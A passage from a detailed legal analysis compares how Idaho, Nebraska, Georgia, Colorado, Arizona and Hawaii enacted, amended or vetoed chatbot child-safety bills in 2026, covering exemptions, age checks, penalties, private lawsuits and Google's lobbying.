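Sam Hiner, the executive director of the Young People's Alliance, told Transformer that the six bills would end up "cementing the status quo". He said legislators would believe they had solved the problem while children remained unprotected. In Colorado, Antonia Merzon of the advocacy group Blue Rising said the duty to take "reasonable measures" would let operators decide for themselves what was reasonable, according to Kiowa County Press' *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn’t do enough to protect kids*.

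Representative Camacho, who defended the wording, replied that it was a familiar legal standard, like a landlord's duty to keep a home habitable. Camacho was right that a court would have the final say, but few cases may reach court if only an agency with no extra staff can bring them.

Supporters argued that children needed some protection immediately. Hawaii's State Council on Mental Health called SB 3001 "a starting point" that could be refined later. Representative Javier Mabrey, a sponsor of Colorado's bill, said every day of delay exposed young people to technology designed to encourage emotional dependence, according to The Denver Gazette's *Bipartisan Colorado bill targeting AI chatbot risks advances*. Google described good legislation as a "responsibility floor" for the whole industry.

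Hiner's prediction had only limited support at that point. California and New York already had chatbot laws, but Tobin's own testimony cited new bills in both states that would let people sue, so legislators there evidently did not consider the problem solved. Tobin also warned that lobbyists were presenting California's SB 243 as a national model, and Google had cited that law when it asked Hawaii for less frequent reminders. An early law can therefore weaken later ones in other states even if its own legislature keeps working on the subject.

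SB 3001 is an example of a weak bill that improved. Tobin opposed it on March 18 and again on March 24. After the House committee added limits on manipulative design and deleted the exemptions, Tobin supported it on April 1, but still asked for it to allow private lawsuits and use a broader knowledge standard.

The case for a minimum standard is convincing for duties that a legislature can strengthen later, such as notices and crisis referrals. It is less convincing for the clauses in Arizona's, Hawaii's and Idaho's bills that stopped people from using a violation to support a claim under another law. William Caron, a member of the public who testified in Hawaii, feared that the clause would shield companies from existing consumer-protection law. He probably overstated the effect, since a claim that did not rely on the new statute should survive. But if a court read the clause as broadly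 as Caron did, families could have fewer rights than before the law passed.

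## Idaho, Nebraska and Georgia pass their bills, March to May 2026

Idaho and Nebraska enacted the shared wording with few changes, several of which added exemptions. Georgia's legislators started from the same wording but replaced most of it, and their law is closer to Oregon's and Washington's. The Idaho, Nebraska and Georgia laws all take effect on July 1, 2027.

### Idaho

Senator Ben Toews presented S 1297 to the Idaho Senate State Affairs Committee on February 20. The committee's *Minutes* (2026) list only one other witness, Elizabeth Criner, who testified on behalf of Google. She supported the bill, saying it would hold companies accountable while letting young people benefit from AI, and the minutes record no request from her for changes. KIVI's *Idaho Senate committee advances AI safety bill aimed at protecting minors online* adds that Google expected the bill to set consistent safety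 standards across the industry, much as the company had argued in Hawaii. Transformer had named Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona as states where Google supported the bills, so Idaho was a fourth.

When another senator asked whether other states had similar legislation, Toews said several were addressing the subject. The minutes don't record where Idaho's text came from. The committee approved the bill by voice vote in an 18-minute meeting that also covered three other items.

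On March 17 the Idaho Senate adopted Toews's proposed changes (Idaho Legislature, *Senate Amendment to S.B. No. 1297*, 2026). They added two exemptions, both similar to ones in California's SB 243. One covers a chatbot in a video game if it replies only about the game and doesn't discuss mental health, self-harm or material harmful to minors.

Those conditions may have little effect, because Idaho kept its broader exemption for embedded chatbots. A game's chatbot that discusses self-harm with a 14-year-old would lose the video-game exemption, but its operator could still argue that it is exempt as a feature within another software application. A court might reject that argument because it would make the video-game conditions pointless, but the text leaves the question open.

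The second new exemption covers chatbots used "only" for customer service, a business's operations, productivity, or certain kinds of research and technical help. ChatGPT would not qualify, because people also use it for other things. A writing assistant sold for drafting essays and emails might qualify, and its operator would then not need a protocol for responding to a student who mentions suicide in a draft.

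The amendment also made clear that a company counts as an operator if it offers the public a chatbot licensed from another company. Senators did this by deleting "develops and" from the definition in the original bill, the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026). They also deleted "minor" from the clause on account tools, so operators must offer privacy and account settings to adults as well.

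The Idaho Senate passed Senate Bill 1297 on March 19 by 21 to 12, and the House passed it a week later by 54 to 12. The governor signed it on March 31, according to the Idaho Legislature. Of the three states, only Idaho had much opposition in the final votes. The record doesn't include the opponents' reasons, but some may have objected to regulation in general. The Idaho Freedom Foundation's *Senate Bill 1297* (2026) scored the bill at minus two on an index whose criteria include whether a bill gives government more power over the free market.

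The signed law, also titled *Senate Bill No. 1297* (Idaho Legislature, 2026), keeps most of the disputed terms from the original. It still protects only minors with accounts, caps penalties at $500,000 unless actual damages are greater, and bars people from using a violation to support a private suit under another law. The crisis protocol still doesn't mention self-harm.

### Nebraska

FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) records that Nebraska's LB 1185 left committee on February 18 and went to General File, the first stage of debate in the state's single-chamber legislature. The committee had voted for it 8 to 0 after a hearing at which Google and two business groups testified in favour and nobody testified against. Transformer mistakenly reported in March that the bill seemed set to die in committee because it had not moved since February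 18.

The bill did stall there, but its text moved into another bill. Senator Mike Jacobson, the committee's chair, was also sponsoring LB 525, a farm data privacy bill that Governor Jim Pillen had requested. On March 10, a week before Transformer's article, Jacobson filed an amendment to add the chatbot provisions to LB 525, according to FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act and the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026). LB 525 was Jacobson's priority bill, a status that generally helps a Nebraska bill reach the floor.

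Senators adopted the amendment on March 24 by 34 to 0. Unicameral Update's *Ag privacy bill amended to include AI protections, advanced* reports that Senator Eliot Bostar, who introduced LB 1185, argued that minors can easily mistake a chatbot for a person or come to rely on it emotionally. The combined bill passed on April 10 by 49 to 0, according to Unicameral Update's *Ag privacy, AI protections for minors approved*, and Pillen signed it on April 14. The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of support for the chatbot rules than it looks, because the bill also covered farm data.

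### What AM 2094 changed

Before Nebraska's committee approved LB 1185, it adopted amendment AM 2094, which carried over into the final law. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists seven changes, three of which do more than tidy the wording.

The first exempts a chatbot that a business uses "solely for customer service" or strictly to give information about its products and customers' accounts. An airline's chatbot that rebooks flights would qualify. This exemption is narrower than Idaho's, which also covers productivity tools, so it is less likely to exempt a product that people might confide in.

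The second change removed "develops and" from the definition of an operator, as Idaho's senators did a month later. Nebraska's committee also rewrote the developer safe harbour to refer to a "conversational" AI system and a "third party operator". Idaho's amendment added both terms to its own safe harbour, along with the phrase "made available to the public".

On March 4, Google had proposed adding "conversational" and "made available to the public" to Hawaii's safe harbour, so the same edits were probably circulating among several states. Google also supported the bills in Idaho and Nebraska, but neither state's record shows who suggested the wording. Georgia's original bill contained "made available to the public" before Google's letter, and Idaho's senators could have copied the rest from Nebraska.

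The third change, also in AM 2094, was to enforcement. The original bill, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026), provided that the attorney general "shall enforce" the act, and the amendment replaced "shall" with "may". The original wording might not have forced the attorney general to sue anyone, since courts rarely order a prosecutor to bring a particular case. But the new wording makes it harder to argue that the attorney general has any duty to act. The act gives injured users no right to sue under it, so its rules could go unenforced if the attorney general had other priorities.

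### Nebraska's final terms

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), as signed, exempts embedded chatbots and protects only minors with accounts. As in the original bill, the attorney general can seek both actual damages and penalties of up to $500,000. The final text adds that the penalties go to the state treasurer, so an injured family could benefit only from the damages.

The Nebraska committee statement describes the attorney general's enforcement power as exclusive, but the chatbot provisions don't use that word. The farm-data provisions in the same law make the attorney general's authority the "exclusive remedy" for violations. A court could infer that legislators knew how to rule out other remedies and chose not to for chatbots. A Nebraska family therefore has a better chance than an Idaho family of using a violation as evidence in a negligence case.

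Under the farm-data rules, the attorney general must give a company 45 days to correct some violations before suing for a penalty, but chatbot operators get no such period.

The law firm Orrick wrote in *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) that Idaho's act closely follows Nebraska's model. The two are very similar, but Idaho's governor signed first, and Idaho's act bans using a violation to support other lawsuits, a provision that is in Arizona's bill but not Nebraska's. A common source explains the resemblance better than copying from Nebraska alone.

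### Georgia rewrites its bill

Georgia's Senate made SB 540 much stricter before passing it 54 to 0 on March 6. A committee substitute had already removed the $500,000 cap on penalties. The floor amendment that deleted the exemption for embedded chatbots also raised the maximum penalty from $1,000 to $10,000 per violation and added age checks, according to the Georgia General Assembly's text.

The House then replaced most of the bill. Its technology committee dropped the term "conversational AI service" and used "AI companion chatbot", which it defined as a chatbot that can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The committee's substitute resembles Washington's new law in its definition, its hourly reminders for minors and its list of manipulative techniques. It also briefly restored the exemption for embedded chatbots.

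In the Georgia General Assembly text that became law, the House Rules Committee removed the embedded exemption again and replaced the definition with one close to Oregon's. The House passed this version 166 to 0 on March 25, and the Senate accepted it 44 to 1 two days later, according to PRIA's *Online Internet Safety; certain disclosures related to conversational AI services; require*.

| | Introduced, February 19 | Passed by the Senate, March 6 | Signed, May 11 |
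|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Conversational AI services | Conversational AI services | AI companion chatbots |
| Embedded chatbots | Exempt | Covered, unless another exemption applies | Covered if they are companions |
| Minors protected | Account holders | Account holders | Users the operator knows or should know are minors |
| AI notices for minors | A permanent label, or at the start and every three hours | Same | At the start and every hour |
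| Age checks | None | For services that could produce sexually explicit content | For features that may produce it |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 per violation, $500,000 in total | $10,000 per violation, no cap | $10,000 per knowing violation, no cap |
| Other legal remedies | Not mentioned | Preserved | Preserved |

### Which chatbots Georgia's law covers

Georgia's signed law uses Oregon's three-part test, so a companion must remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue. The definition still covers embedded chatbots that meet this test, because it doesn't require a companion to have its own app. The Georgia General Assembly text also requires operators to publish their crisis protocols "within any application through which" the companion is available. An assistant that only summarises documents would not count as a companion. Snapchat's My AI already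 remembers earlier conversations, so it would probably count if it asks emotional questions unprompted.

The Rules Committee added an exemption for chatbots related to films, television, games and theme parks, provided they keep to the work or venue in question and avoid subjects such as mental health and self-harm. A studio could offer a chatbot that answers questions about a film's plot, for example. But the exemption would not cover an open-ended companion, such as the one Sewell Setzer used, merely because it imitates a fictional character.

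The committee also loosened the customer-service exemption. The earlier House version exempted a customer-service chatbot only if it avoided sustaining a relationship and wasn't designed to elicit emotional attachment. The final text joins these conditions with "or", so a shop's chatbot can remember a customer for years and remain exempt, as long as the shop didn't design it to create an attachment.

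### Georgia's rules for minors

Every user must get a notice that the companion is artificial at the start of a session and at least every three hours. The interval drops to one hour if the operator knows or reasonably should know that the user is a minor, or if the companion is aimed at minors. As introduced, the bill would have let an operator rely on a permanent label, which a child might soon stop noticing.

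The "reasonably should have known" standard is close to the one Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance sought in Hawaii. Most of the protections no longer depend on having an account.

Georgia's law also fixes a weakness in the shared wording on romantic statements. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from simulating a romantic or sexual relationship with a minor, whether or not it discloses that it is a machine. They must take similar measures to prevent it from encouraging the minor to keep secrets from parents, giving excessive praise meant to deepen attachment, or simulating loneliness when the minor tries to leave.

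Georgia's rules on self-harm go further too. The crisis protocol must include ways to recognise warning signs, measures to prevent harmful content, and a procedure for escalating repeated or severe signs. The wording is flawed because it requires operators to identify "expressions of severe harm" but defines severe harm as a significant injury, which a user who is only thinking about suicide has not yet suffered. A court would probably read the requirement as covering such a user, because the protocol must refer people to the 988 crisis line.

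The age-check requirement became narrower. The Senate's version would have applied the checks to any service that "could provide" sexually explicit content, which might have included most general-purpose chatbots. It suggested government identification as one method. The signed law applies them to a particular "feature or mode" and allows less intrusive methods, such as estimating a user's age. Operators may not sell data from the checks or use it for anything else, and they must delete it within 24 hours unless the law permits a longer period.

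An operator could still be unsure whether it needs the checks. "Synthetic content" includes text, so if users can trick an ordinary companion chatbot into writing an explicit story, the chatbot arguably has a feature that "may generate" such content.

### How Georgia enforces its law

The law counts each day as a separate violation for each affected user. Oregon's law does not specify how to count violations. If an operator knowingly fails to give hourly reminders to 200 minors for 30 days, it commits 6,000 violations and could owe up to $60 million.

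But the civil penalty applies only to a "knowing violation", a condition the Senate's version lacked. If an operator failed to send the reminders because of a software fault it didn't know about, the attorney general could seek compensatory damages, legal costs and a court order, but no civil penalty.

The attorney general may also give a first-time violator 30 days to correct the problem, unless the case involves knowing misconduct, sexual exploitation of a minor or misconduct related to self-harm. Since civil penalties require a knowing violation, this cure period mainly spares careless operators from damages, costs and court orders.

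Unlike Idaho's and Nebraska's laws, Georgia's expressly lets the attorney general issue rules and guidance, including on what counts as "reasonable measures". That could partly answer Antonia Merzon's complaint about the same phrase in Colorado's bill, though the attorney general doesn't have to issue any rules.

According to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, *Georgia Joins Other States in Regulating AI Companions* (2026), Georgia's law has no private right of action. Another summary, Riggall's *Ga. Law Expands Safeguards For Chatbot Users* (2026), goes further and describes the law as barring private litigation over violations.

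The first description is a fair reading, because the law authorises only the attorney general to sue. The second is too strong, because the text does not expressly ban private suits, and nothing in it may "impair any other remedy available at law or equity". A family could still sue for negligence and use the violation as evidence that the operator was careless. Idaho's law blocks at least some uses of that argument.

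The National Law Review also suggests that Georgia's law requires more than other states' companion laws. That is doubtful for Washington's law, which has a similar list of manipulative techniques and lets injured users sue.

### CCIA's veto request and the signing

In CCIA's April 2 letter, *SB 540* (2026), Tom Mann asked Governor Brian Kemp to veto the bill. The trade association argued that age checks would expose adults and children to data breaches, that the definitions were too vague, and that companies would shut out minors to avoid liability. It also objected to a patchwork of state laws.

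Some of these objections don't match the bill that passed. CCIA objected to "parental access to all interactions", but the bill doesn't require this. The closest provision, in the House technology committee's version, would only have required operators to alert a linked parent when a child appeared at risk of severe harm. The Rules Committee had already deleted it.

CCIA also argued that the bill regulated content according to whether it was "harmful to minors", a term the bill doesn't define. The phrase appears only in the exemption for games and entertainment, so it doesn't determine what other companion chatbots may discuss. CCIA asked whether the bill might cover customer-service bots and productivity tools, but the bill explicitly exempts many of them.

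The objection to "reasonably should have known" is more persuasive, as it was against Tobin's wording in Hawaii. Penalties apply only to "knowing" violations, which gives companies less reason to check everyone's age, but an operator could still owe damages for a mistake.

Kemp signed the bill on May 11, the date given by both PRIA and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The later date, May 15, is when the Georgia Senate Press Office announced the signing in *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540 to Protect Children* (2026). The announcement describes the law as covering "conversational artificial intelligence platforms", although the House had narrowed it to companions.

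The Rules Committee had added the July 2027 start date. Representative Todd Jones, a co-sponsor, said the delay would give Washington "about a year and three months to get it right", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (2026). The article also reported that Georgia Republicans were wary of angering President Trump.

### What became of the carve-outs

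The table compares each signed law with its first draft.

| Carve-out | Idaho | Nebraska | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded chatbots | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Chatbots for a narrow topic | Kept | Kept | Replaced by a narrower exemption for curriculum-based tools |
| Voice assistants | Kept | Kept | Narrowed to stand-alone devices not designed for companionship |
| Customer service | Added, along with productivity tools | Added | Added, with conditions |
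| Games and entertainment | Added for video games | None | Added for games, film, television and theme parks |
| Developer safe harbour | Reworded | Reworded | Kept |

Georgia's safe harbour still protects the developer of a "conversational AI service", a term the final law no longer defines or uses elsewhere. A court would probably read the term as including companions, but lawyers could dispute that reading. Nebraska's clause still contains the words "for such developer", an apparent drafting error from its first version.

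Georgia removed or narrowed more of the original carve-outs, but its law doesn't protect every child better. If a 15-year-old uses a general-purpose chatbot, Georgia's law, like Oregon's, protects her only if the chatbot counts as a companion. Idaho's and Nebraska's laws instead protect her if she has an account and gives her real age. If she confides in an AI friend inside a social media app, only Georgia's law could require a crisis protocol, and it could protect her even without an account.

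## Colorado, Arizona and Hawaii, March to July 2026

Colorado and Hawaii, like Georgia, rejected the blanket exemption for embedded chatbots. Colorado's House removed it, and the Senate then added a narrower one. Hawaii's legislators dropped the exemptions and limited their law to companion chatbots. Arizona's bill kept the penalty cap and the bar on private lawsuits from the shared wording, and Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed the bill.

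### Colorado's exemption for embedded chatbots

Colorado's HB 26-1263 originally exempted any chatbot that was a feature within another application, as the other five bills did. The text that the House adopted on April 20, *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), no longer contained that exemption. Under that version, an AI friend inside a social media app would have had to comply unless another exemption applied.

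On May 5 a Senate committee adopted amendment L.019, which restored the exemption except for features that are designed for companionship or are part of a social media platform.

The amendment's wording is less clear than its purpose, because the Colorado General Assembly text also requires that the feature not be a "conversational artificial intelligence service", the term the clause helps define. Read literally, this would deny the exemption to a general-purpose assistant in a web browser, which primarily simulates conversation. The exemption would then apply only to features the law never covered. A court would probably look for a reading that gives the clause some effect, so the browser assistant might still be exempt.

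It is also unclear whether the companionship condition applies to the feature or to the application that contains it. A company that puts an AI friend in a photo editor could argue that the editor was not designed for companionship. That argument would defeat the point of the amendment, and a court would probably reject it.

The law that Governor Jared Polis signed on May 29 very probably contains this exemption. L.019 also introduced a new definition of an operator, and the legislature's summary of the enacted law, which BillTrack50 links to, uses that definition. But senators adopted four more amendments on May 8, and one of them could have changed the exemption again.

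### Colorado's other exemptions

L.019 also loosened the exemption for voice assistants. The House had limited it to assistants that cannot "maintain" dialogue about suicide or self-harm, and the Senate committee replaced "maintain" with "encourage". A phone's assistant could then discuss suicide with a teenager who raised the subject and still be exempt from the crisis protocol, as long as it could not encourage such a conversation.

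The House had kept the stricter condition for exempting chatbots limited to a narrow topic, and L.019 did not change it. A chatbot designed only to discuss anxiety would probably lose the exemption, because its users are likely to mention self-harm. The condition may be too strict for some harmless products. A mathematics tutor qualifies only if it "cannot" produce sexually explicit output, and few companies could guarantee that no user will trick their chatbot into producing it.

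Other exemptions have no such conditions. The House text exempts software designed primarily for shopping, payments or customer service, regardless of what users tell it. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor of the bill, added exemptions for health care and schools through the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment*. The health-care exemption covers any chatbot used by an entity subject to a state law on health-care liability. A hospital's chatbot could therefore be exempt, even though patients may be especially likely to mention suicidal thoughts. Hospitals do, however, have professional duties of their own. The school exemption applies only to tools that are not designed for emotional companionship.

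Colorado's legislators removed the developer safe harbour, the clause that protects a model's maker when another company breaks the law. Eichen and Leong found such a clause in the laws of Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska, so Colorado's is the only one of the five enacted laws without it. The practical difference is small because Colorado's duties still apply only to operators.

L.019 clarified the definition of an operator. The definition covers a company that develops a chatbot and makes it publicly available, and also one that "offers" a chatbot to a consumer. Under the second part, a website that offers a licensed chatbot would be an operator. The original bill had left this unclear.

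### Estimating users' ages

Colorado's law requires operators to use "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods to estimate the ages of their users, including guests. None of the six original bills required this. An operator must provide the extra protections if it knows or is reasonably certain that a user is a minor.

Mick Tobin complained in Hawaii that an operator could avoid its duties by never asking how old its users were. In Colorado, failing to ask could itself break the law, which largely answers his complaint. The duty to ask also makes the Chamber of Progress's privacy objection more persuasive, because an operator must now learn something about every adult to identify the children.

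The law does not specify which methods are good enough. Asking for a date of birth might qualify, since the House text lets operators "estimate or obtain" an age, but a child can easily give a false date. By contrast, Eichen and Leong describe a New York bill, then awaiting the governor's signature, under which users could not confirm that they are adults just by saying so.

The duties start on January 1, 2027, according to the legislature's summary. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) gives August 12, 2026 as the date the act takes effect. The dates are compatible because an act can take effect before its requirements apply. However, the House text put the sentence on age estimation before the words "on and after January 1, 2027". If that order remained in the final act, someone could argue that the duty to estimate ages began in August, though the summary supports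 the later date.

### What else the law requires

The House corrected the original bill's odd rules on notices. Under that bill, an operator could satisfy its duty to a child just by answering when asked whether the chatbot was human. It must now also provide either a permanent label or a notice at the start of each session and every three hours. Adults must receive notices even if nobody would mistake the chatbot for a person.

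The House text also has a stricter crisis protocol. It requires referring a user to a crisis service, where the original bill required only "reasonable efforts" to do so, and it requires a procedure for escalating repeated or severe signs. Operators must report on their protocols to the attorney general each year from July 2027. As in Oregon, the first reports would cover 2026, before the duties applied.

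Eichen and Leong include Colorado among the states that require evidence-based methods for detecting suicidal thoughts, a requirement they say rules out simple keyword filters. In the House text, that requirement applies only to measurements for the annual report, so an operator could still argue that a keyword filter is enough to trigger its crisis protocol.

The original bill barred presenting a chatbot's answers as equivalent to a licensed professional's, even by implication. The House limited the rule to knowing or reckless use of words that state the equivalence, so a chatbot that adopted a therapist's manner without claiming to be a therapist would be less likely to break it. Legislators also dropped accountants and financial planners from the list of professions and added mental health professionals and dietitians.

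Limits on sexual content could lead a cautious operator to block teenagers' questions about abortion or contraception. To guard against this, the law states that it does not limit access to information protected by the state constitution's provision on abortion.

### The dispute over "technically feasible"

The bill's strongest public opponents in Colorado were parents and child-safety groups. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB26-1263* (2026), a record of the May 5 committee hearing, lists ten witnesses against the bill, eight for it and two who wanted changes. The opponents included Blue Rising, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Social Media Victims Law Center. The state's parent-teacher association and the advocacy group Healthier Colorado supported it. No technology company or trade group is listed as a speaker, though written testimony was filed separately.

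One opponent was Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana Peralta died by suicide in November 2023 at age 13. Montoya said a chatbot had sexually groomed Juliana and did nothing when she shared suicidal thoughts, according to the Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026). Montoya objected to a House change that required "technically feasible" measures against sexual content instead of "reasonable" ones. She argued that companies would decide for themselves what was feasible, and asked Polis to veto the bill.

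Healthier Colorado read the phrase in the opposite way in *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026), arguing that the only question is whether a technology can do something, regardless of its cost to the company. On that reading, the new standard is stricter than the old one, because a company could no longer reject an effective filter as too expensive.

Healthier Colorado's reading of the words is better, but Montoya's concern is still reasonable. The House text does not define the phrase, and the companies know the most about what their systems can do. Even the Colorado House Democrats, who include the bill's two House sponsors, described the duty differently, as taking "reasonable steps".

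*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) points out that the law keeps the "reasonable" standard for emotional dependence. In August, the state's attorney general proposed rules that would help settle both standards. Under them, the attorney general would consider which safeguards were available, how well they worked, and whether the company had tested and monitored its product.

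Senator Kyle Mullica, whose district includes Montoya's home, won a further change on the Senate floor that requires a chatbot to end a conversation with a minor if the conversation turns sexual. The Miami Herald reported that this applies even if the chatbot raised the subject, but the legislature's summary mentions only a response to "a user prompt". If the summary is precise, the rule might not cover a chatbot that raises the subject itself, which is closer to what Montoya described. Mullica also voted for an amendment to address the "technically feasible" language, but it failed.

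Montoya said technology companies had "undoubtedly" shaped the bill behind the scenes, but the Miami Herald's report gives no evidence for this. Along with the changes she disliked, the House made others that companies were unlikely to have wanted, including higher penalties.

The final votes divided both parties and were closer than in Georgia or Nebraska. The Senate passed the bill on May 11 by 24 to 11, and the House passed the amended version the next day by 42 to 22.

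### How much a violation costs in Colorado

Camacho raised the original penalty of $1,000 per violation to $5,000 through the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment*, a different amendment from the one of the same title on health care and schools. The amendment also made each unlawful output a separate violation. If a companion sent 40 unlawful messages to each of 500 minors, the operator would owe $100 million for 20,000 violations. In Oregon, the same messages would cost at most $20 million in fixed damages.

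These terms may not have survived the Senate. Eichen and Leong list the $5,000 penalty and the count by output, but Healthier Colorado's announcement gives $20,000 per violation. That is the general maximum under Colorado's consumer-protection act, a maximum the House text had expressly replaced. The summary printed with the House text mentioned a penalty, but the legislature's summary of the enacted law does not. Senators may have deleted the special penalty and left the general one in place. If so, they may also have deleted the rule on counting outputs. Neither figure comes with a cap on the total.

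Large penalties will have little effect if nobody seeks them. Eichen and Leong found no private right of action in Colorado's law and wrote that only the attorney general can enforce it. The Legislative Council Staff projected no state revenue from the law and described the attorney general's extra work as collecting and publishing the annual reports, without mentioning investigations or lawsuits.

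### Whether Colorado's law is the strongest

Healthier Colorado announced the signing under the heading "Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law in the Country". The title of a paper by the lawyers Fox and Shah (2026), *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*, emphasizes the law's exemptions instead.

The claim has some basis. Colorado's law covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether or not they simulate a relationship, and it protects users without accounts as well as account holders. It is also the only one of the five enacted laws with a general duty to estimate users' ages. Of the five, it is the most likely to protect a 15-year-old who uses a stand-alone chatbot without an account.

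But the announcement overstates some of the law's terms. It lists "streaks" and "badges" among the prohibited rewards, while the House text bars only rewards at unpredictable intervals. It also refers to a ban, which the House had removed, on "implying" that a chatbot offers professional care.

Other states' laws are stronger in important ways. Oregon and Washington let injured users sue. Connecticut's law, as Tobey and colleagues describe it, forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This is stricter than requiring a company to take measures against harmful output, and it resembles LEAD for Kids, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed as too broad.

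Iman Jodeh, one of the Colorado law's Senate sponsors, was more modest, saying it "takes the first step" (Murray, 2026, *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*). That is a better description, because the law applies to a wide range of chatbots but has a long list of exemptions and depends on one office for enforcement.

### Arizona's veto

Governor Hobbs vetoed HB 2311 on June 19. Legislators had added provisions on digital identity and data to the shared wording, but she objected that the bill barred families' lawsuits, limited damages and restricted the state's own enforcement actions.

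The objection about lawsuits was well founded, because the original bill also kept families from using a violation to support a claim under another law. The $500,000 limit on damages was less absolute, because it did not apply if actual damages were greater, though it was unclear who could claim those damages. $500,000 would be a small sum for a large company.

The Arizona bill barred private suits, so only the attorney general could have enforced it. Any limit on the attorney general would therefore have mattered more there than in a state where families could sue.

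Newsom had vetoed LEAD for Kids because he thought it restricted companies too much, whereas Hobbs thought Arizona's bill did too little to hold them responsible. Idaho's governor had signed a very similar ban on private lawsuits less than three months earlier.

The veto preserved Arizona families' existing rights under negligence and consumer-protection law, but left the state without a required crisis protocol or special protections for minors. Whether the veto was worthwhile depends largely on how often the attorney general would have enforced the bill. The shared duties were modest, and a later legislature can still enact them without the bar on lawsuits.

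### Hawaii's law becomes a law on companions

Hawaii's SB 3001 changed more than any of the other bills except Georgia's. A House committee deleted all the exemptions in late March. A conference committee, which settles differences between the two chambers, then wrote the final draft. The bill became Act 248 on July 14.

The Act regulates an "AI companion" instead of a "conversational AI service". Eichen and Leong compared the text while it awaited the governor's signature and grouped its definition with Oregon's three-part test.

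This largely answered trade groups' concerns about harmless software without a list of exemptions. A customer-service bot that never asks how a customer is feeling is not a companion. Tobey and colleagues found that Hawaii's was the only one of twelve state laws without exceptions for business uses or other narrow functions. A video-game character that behaved like a companion would have to comply.

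The drawback of the change is that Hawaii's law, like Oregon's and Georgia's, may not cover general-purpose assistants. The original bill would have required a crisis protocol for any stand-alone general-purpose chatbot.

Hawaii's legislators adopted Oregon's definition, which covers a narrow range of chatbots, but kept the knowledge standard from the original bill. The extra protections for minors apply only if the operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor.

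Some duties are broader than those in the shared wording. The crisis protocol also covers violence against others, according to Eichen and Leong. When a user seeks or receives help in a crisis, the operator must prevent the companion from claiming to be human.

The House's broader limits on manipulation seem to have survived only in part, if at all. Eichen and Leong place Hawaii among the states that mainly prohibit unpredictable rewards, rather than those that list manipulative techniques. Their grouping is rough, since it also includes Colorado, whose law restricts simulated emotional dependence. Even so, the result appears closer to Google's request that the House delete the new limits than to Tobin's position.

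### What Google got in the final Act

The table compares Act 248 with the eight edits Google requested in February, mostly to make the bill simpler for companies or more consistent with other states' laws. It relies on the comparisons by Eichen and Leong and by Tobey and colleagues.

| Google's request | Act 248 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remind minors every three hours instead of hourly | Hourly, with a permanent label as an alternative | Refused |
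| Delete the duty to prevent suicide and self-harm content | Not among the states listed as having this duty | Apparently adopted |
| Delete notices on suitability for minors and the operator's duty of care | Only California is listed as requiring a suitability notice | Apparently adopted for the suitability notice |
| Amend the clause on account tools | Requires tools for parents | Unclear, because the comparisons do not give the detailed terms |
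| Delete the unfair-practice clause | Keeps the clause | Refused |
| Stop covering guests | The comparisons do not distinguish guests from account holders | Unclear |
| Stop covering systems integrated into other products | Covers only companions, with no exemption for embedded ones | Partly adopted |
| Delay the law for a year | In force on signing | Refused |

In its first draft, in February, the Senate refused only Google's request about unfair practices. Legislators later restored the hourly interval and dropped the delay, so Google did much worse in the final Act. The draft is good evidence that Google could influence a committee, but it is a poor measure of the company's influence on the law.

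The refusal on reminders matters less than it seems, because an operator can still display a permanent label instead of giving hourly notices.

The change to companions gave Google most of what it wanted on integrated systems, though not in the way it had asked. Its examples, the AI in Google Maps and in Google Docs, are unlikely to count as companions. But a company that puts an AI friend inside a social media app gets no exemption.

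Google also kept something it had not needed to request in February. The Act still has a developer safe harbour.

### Whether families can sue in Hawaii

Eichen and Leong list no private right of action in Hawaii, but they do not discuss the unfair-practice clause. Google had warned in February that this clause would let consumers sue.

The warning had a basis in existing law. Chapter 480 of Hawaii's statutes lets a consumer injured by an unfair or deceptive practice sue for $1,000 or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater. If a violation of Act 248 counts as such a practice, a parent could argue that a companion chatbot's lack of a crisis protocol is enough to bring a claim.

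The original bill blocked that argument by barring the use of violations to support other private suits, since a court would normally apply such a specific bar over a general right to sue. Eichen and Leong state that only the attorney general can enforce the law, which suggests that some bar survived. This is weak evidence, because legislators had strengthened the unfair-practice clause partly so that the Office of Consumer Protection could also enforce the law.

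Even without a bar on private suits, a family would face obstacles. Chapter 480 defines a consumer mainly as someone who buys, tries to buy, or is asked to buy goods or services for personal use. A 15-year-old using a free companion chatbot might not qualify unless the company had tried to sell her a subscription. The company could also dispute whether a law aimed at unfair commerce covers psychological harm. A private suit under the consumer law is therefore possible in theory but would be a risky way to enforce the Act. A negligence claim that did not rely on the Act would avoid these problems.

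The clause has a clearer effect on the state's own cases. Eichen and Leong report penalties of $500 to $10,000 per violation, with each day counting separately, which matches chapter 480's general penalties. An operator that ran a companion for 30 days without a crisis protocol could owe between $15,000 and $300,000. Eichen and Leong list no overall cap, although the original bill had one of $1 million.

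### The six outcomes

Of the five laws, only Hawaii's was in force by the end of July 2026. The column on private suits covers claims brought under the chatbot laws and claims that use a violation of those laws as support.

| State | Outcome | Duties begin | Embedded chatbots | Private suits |
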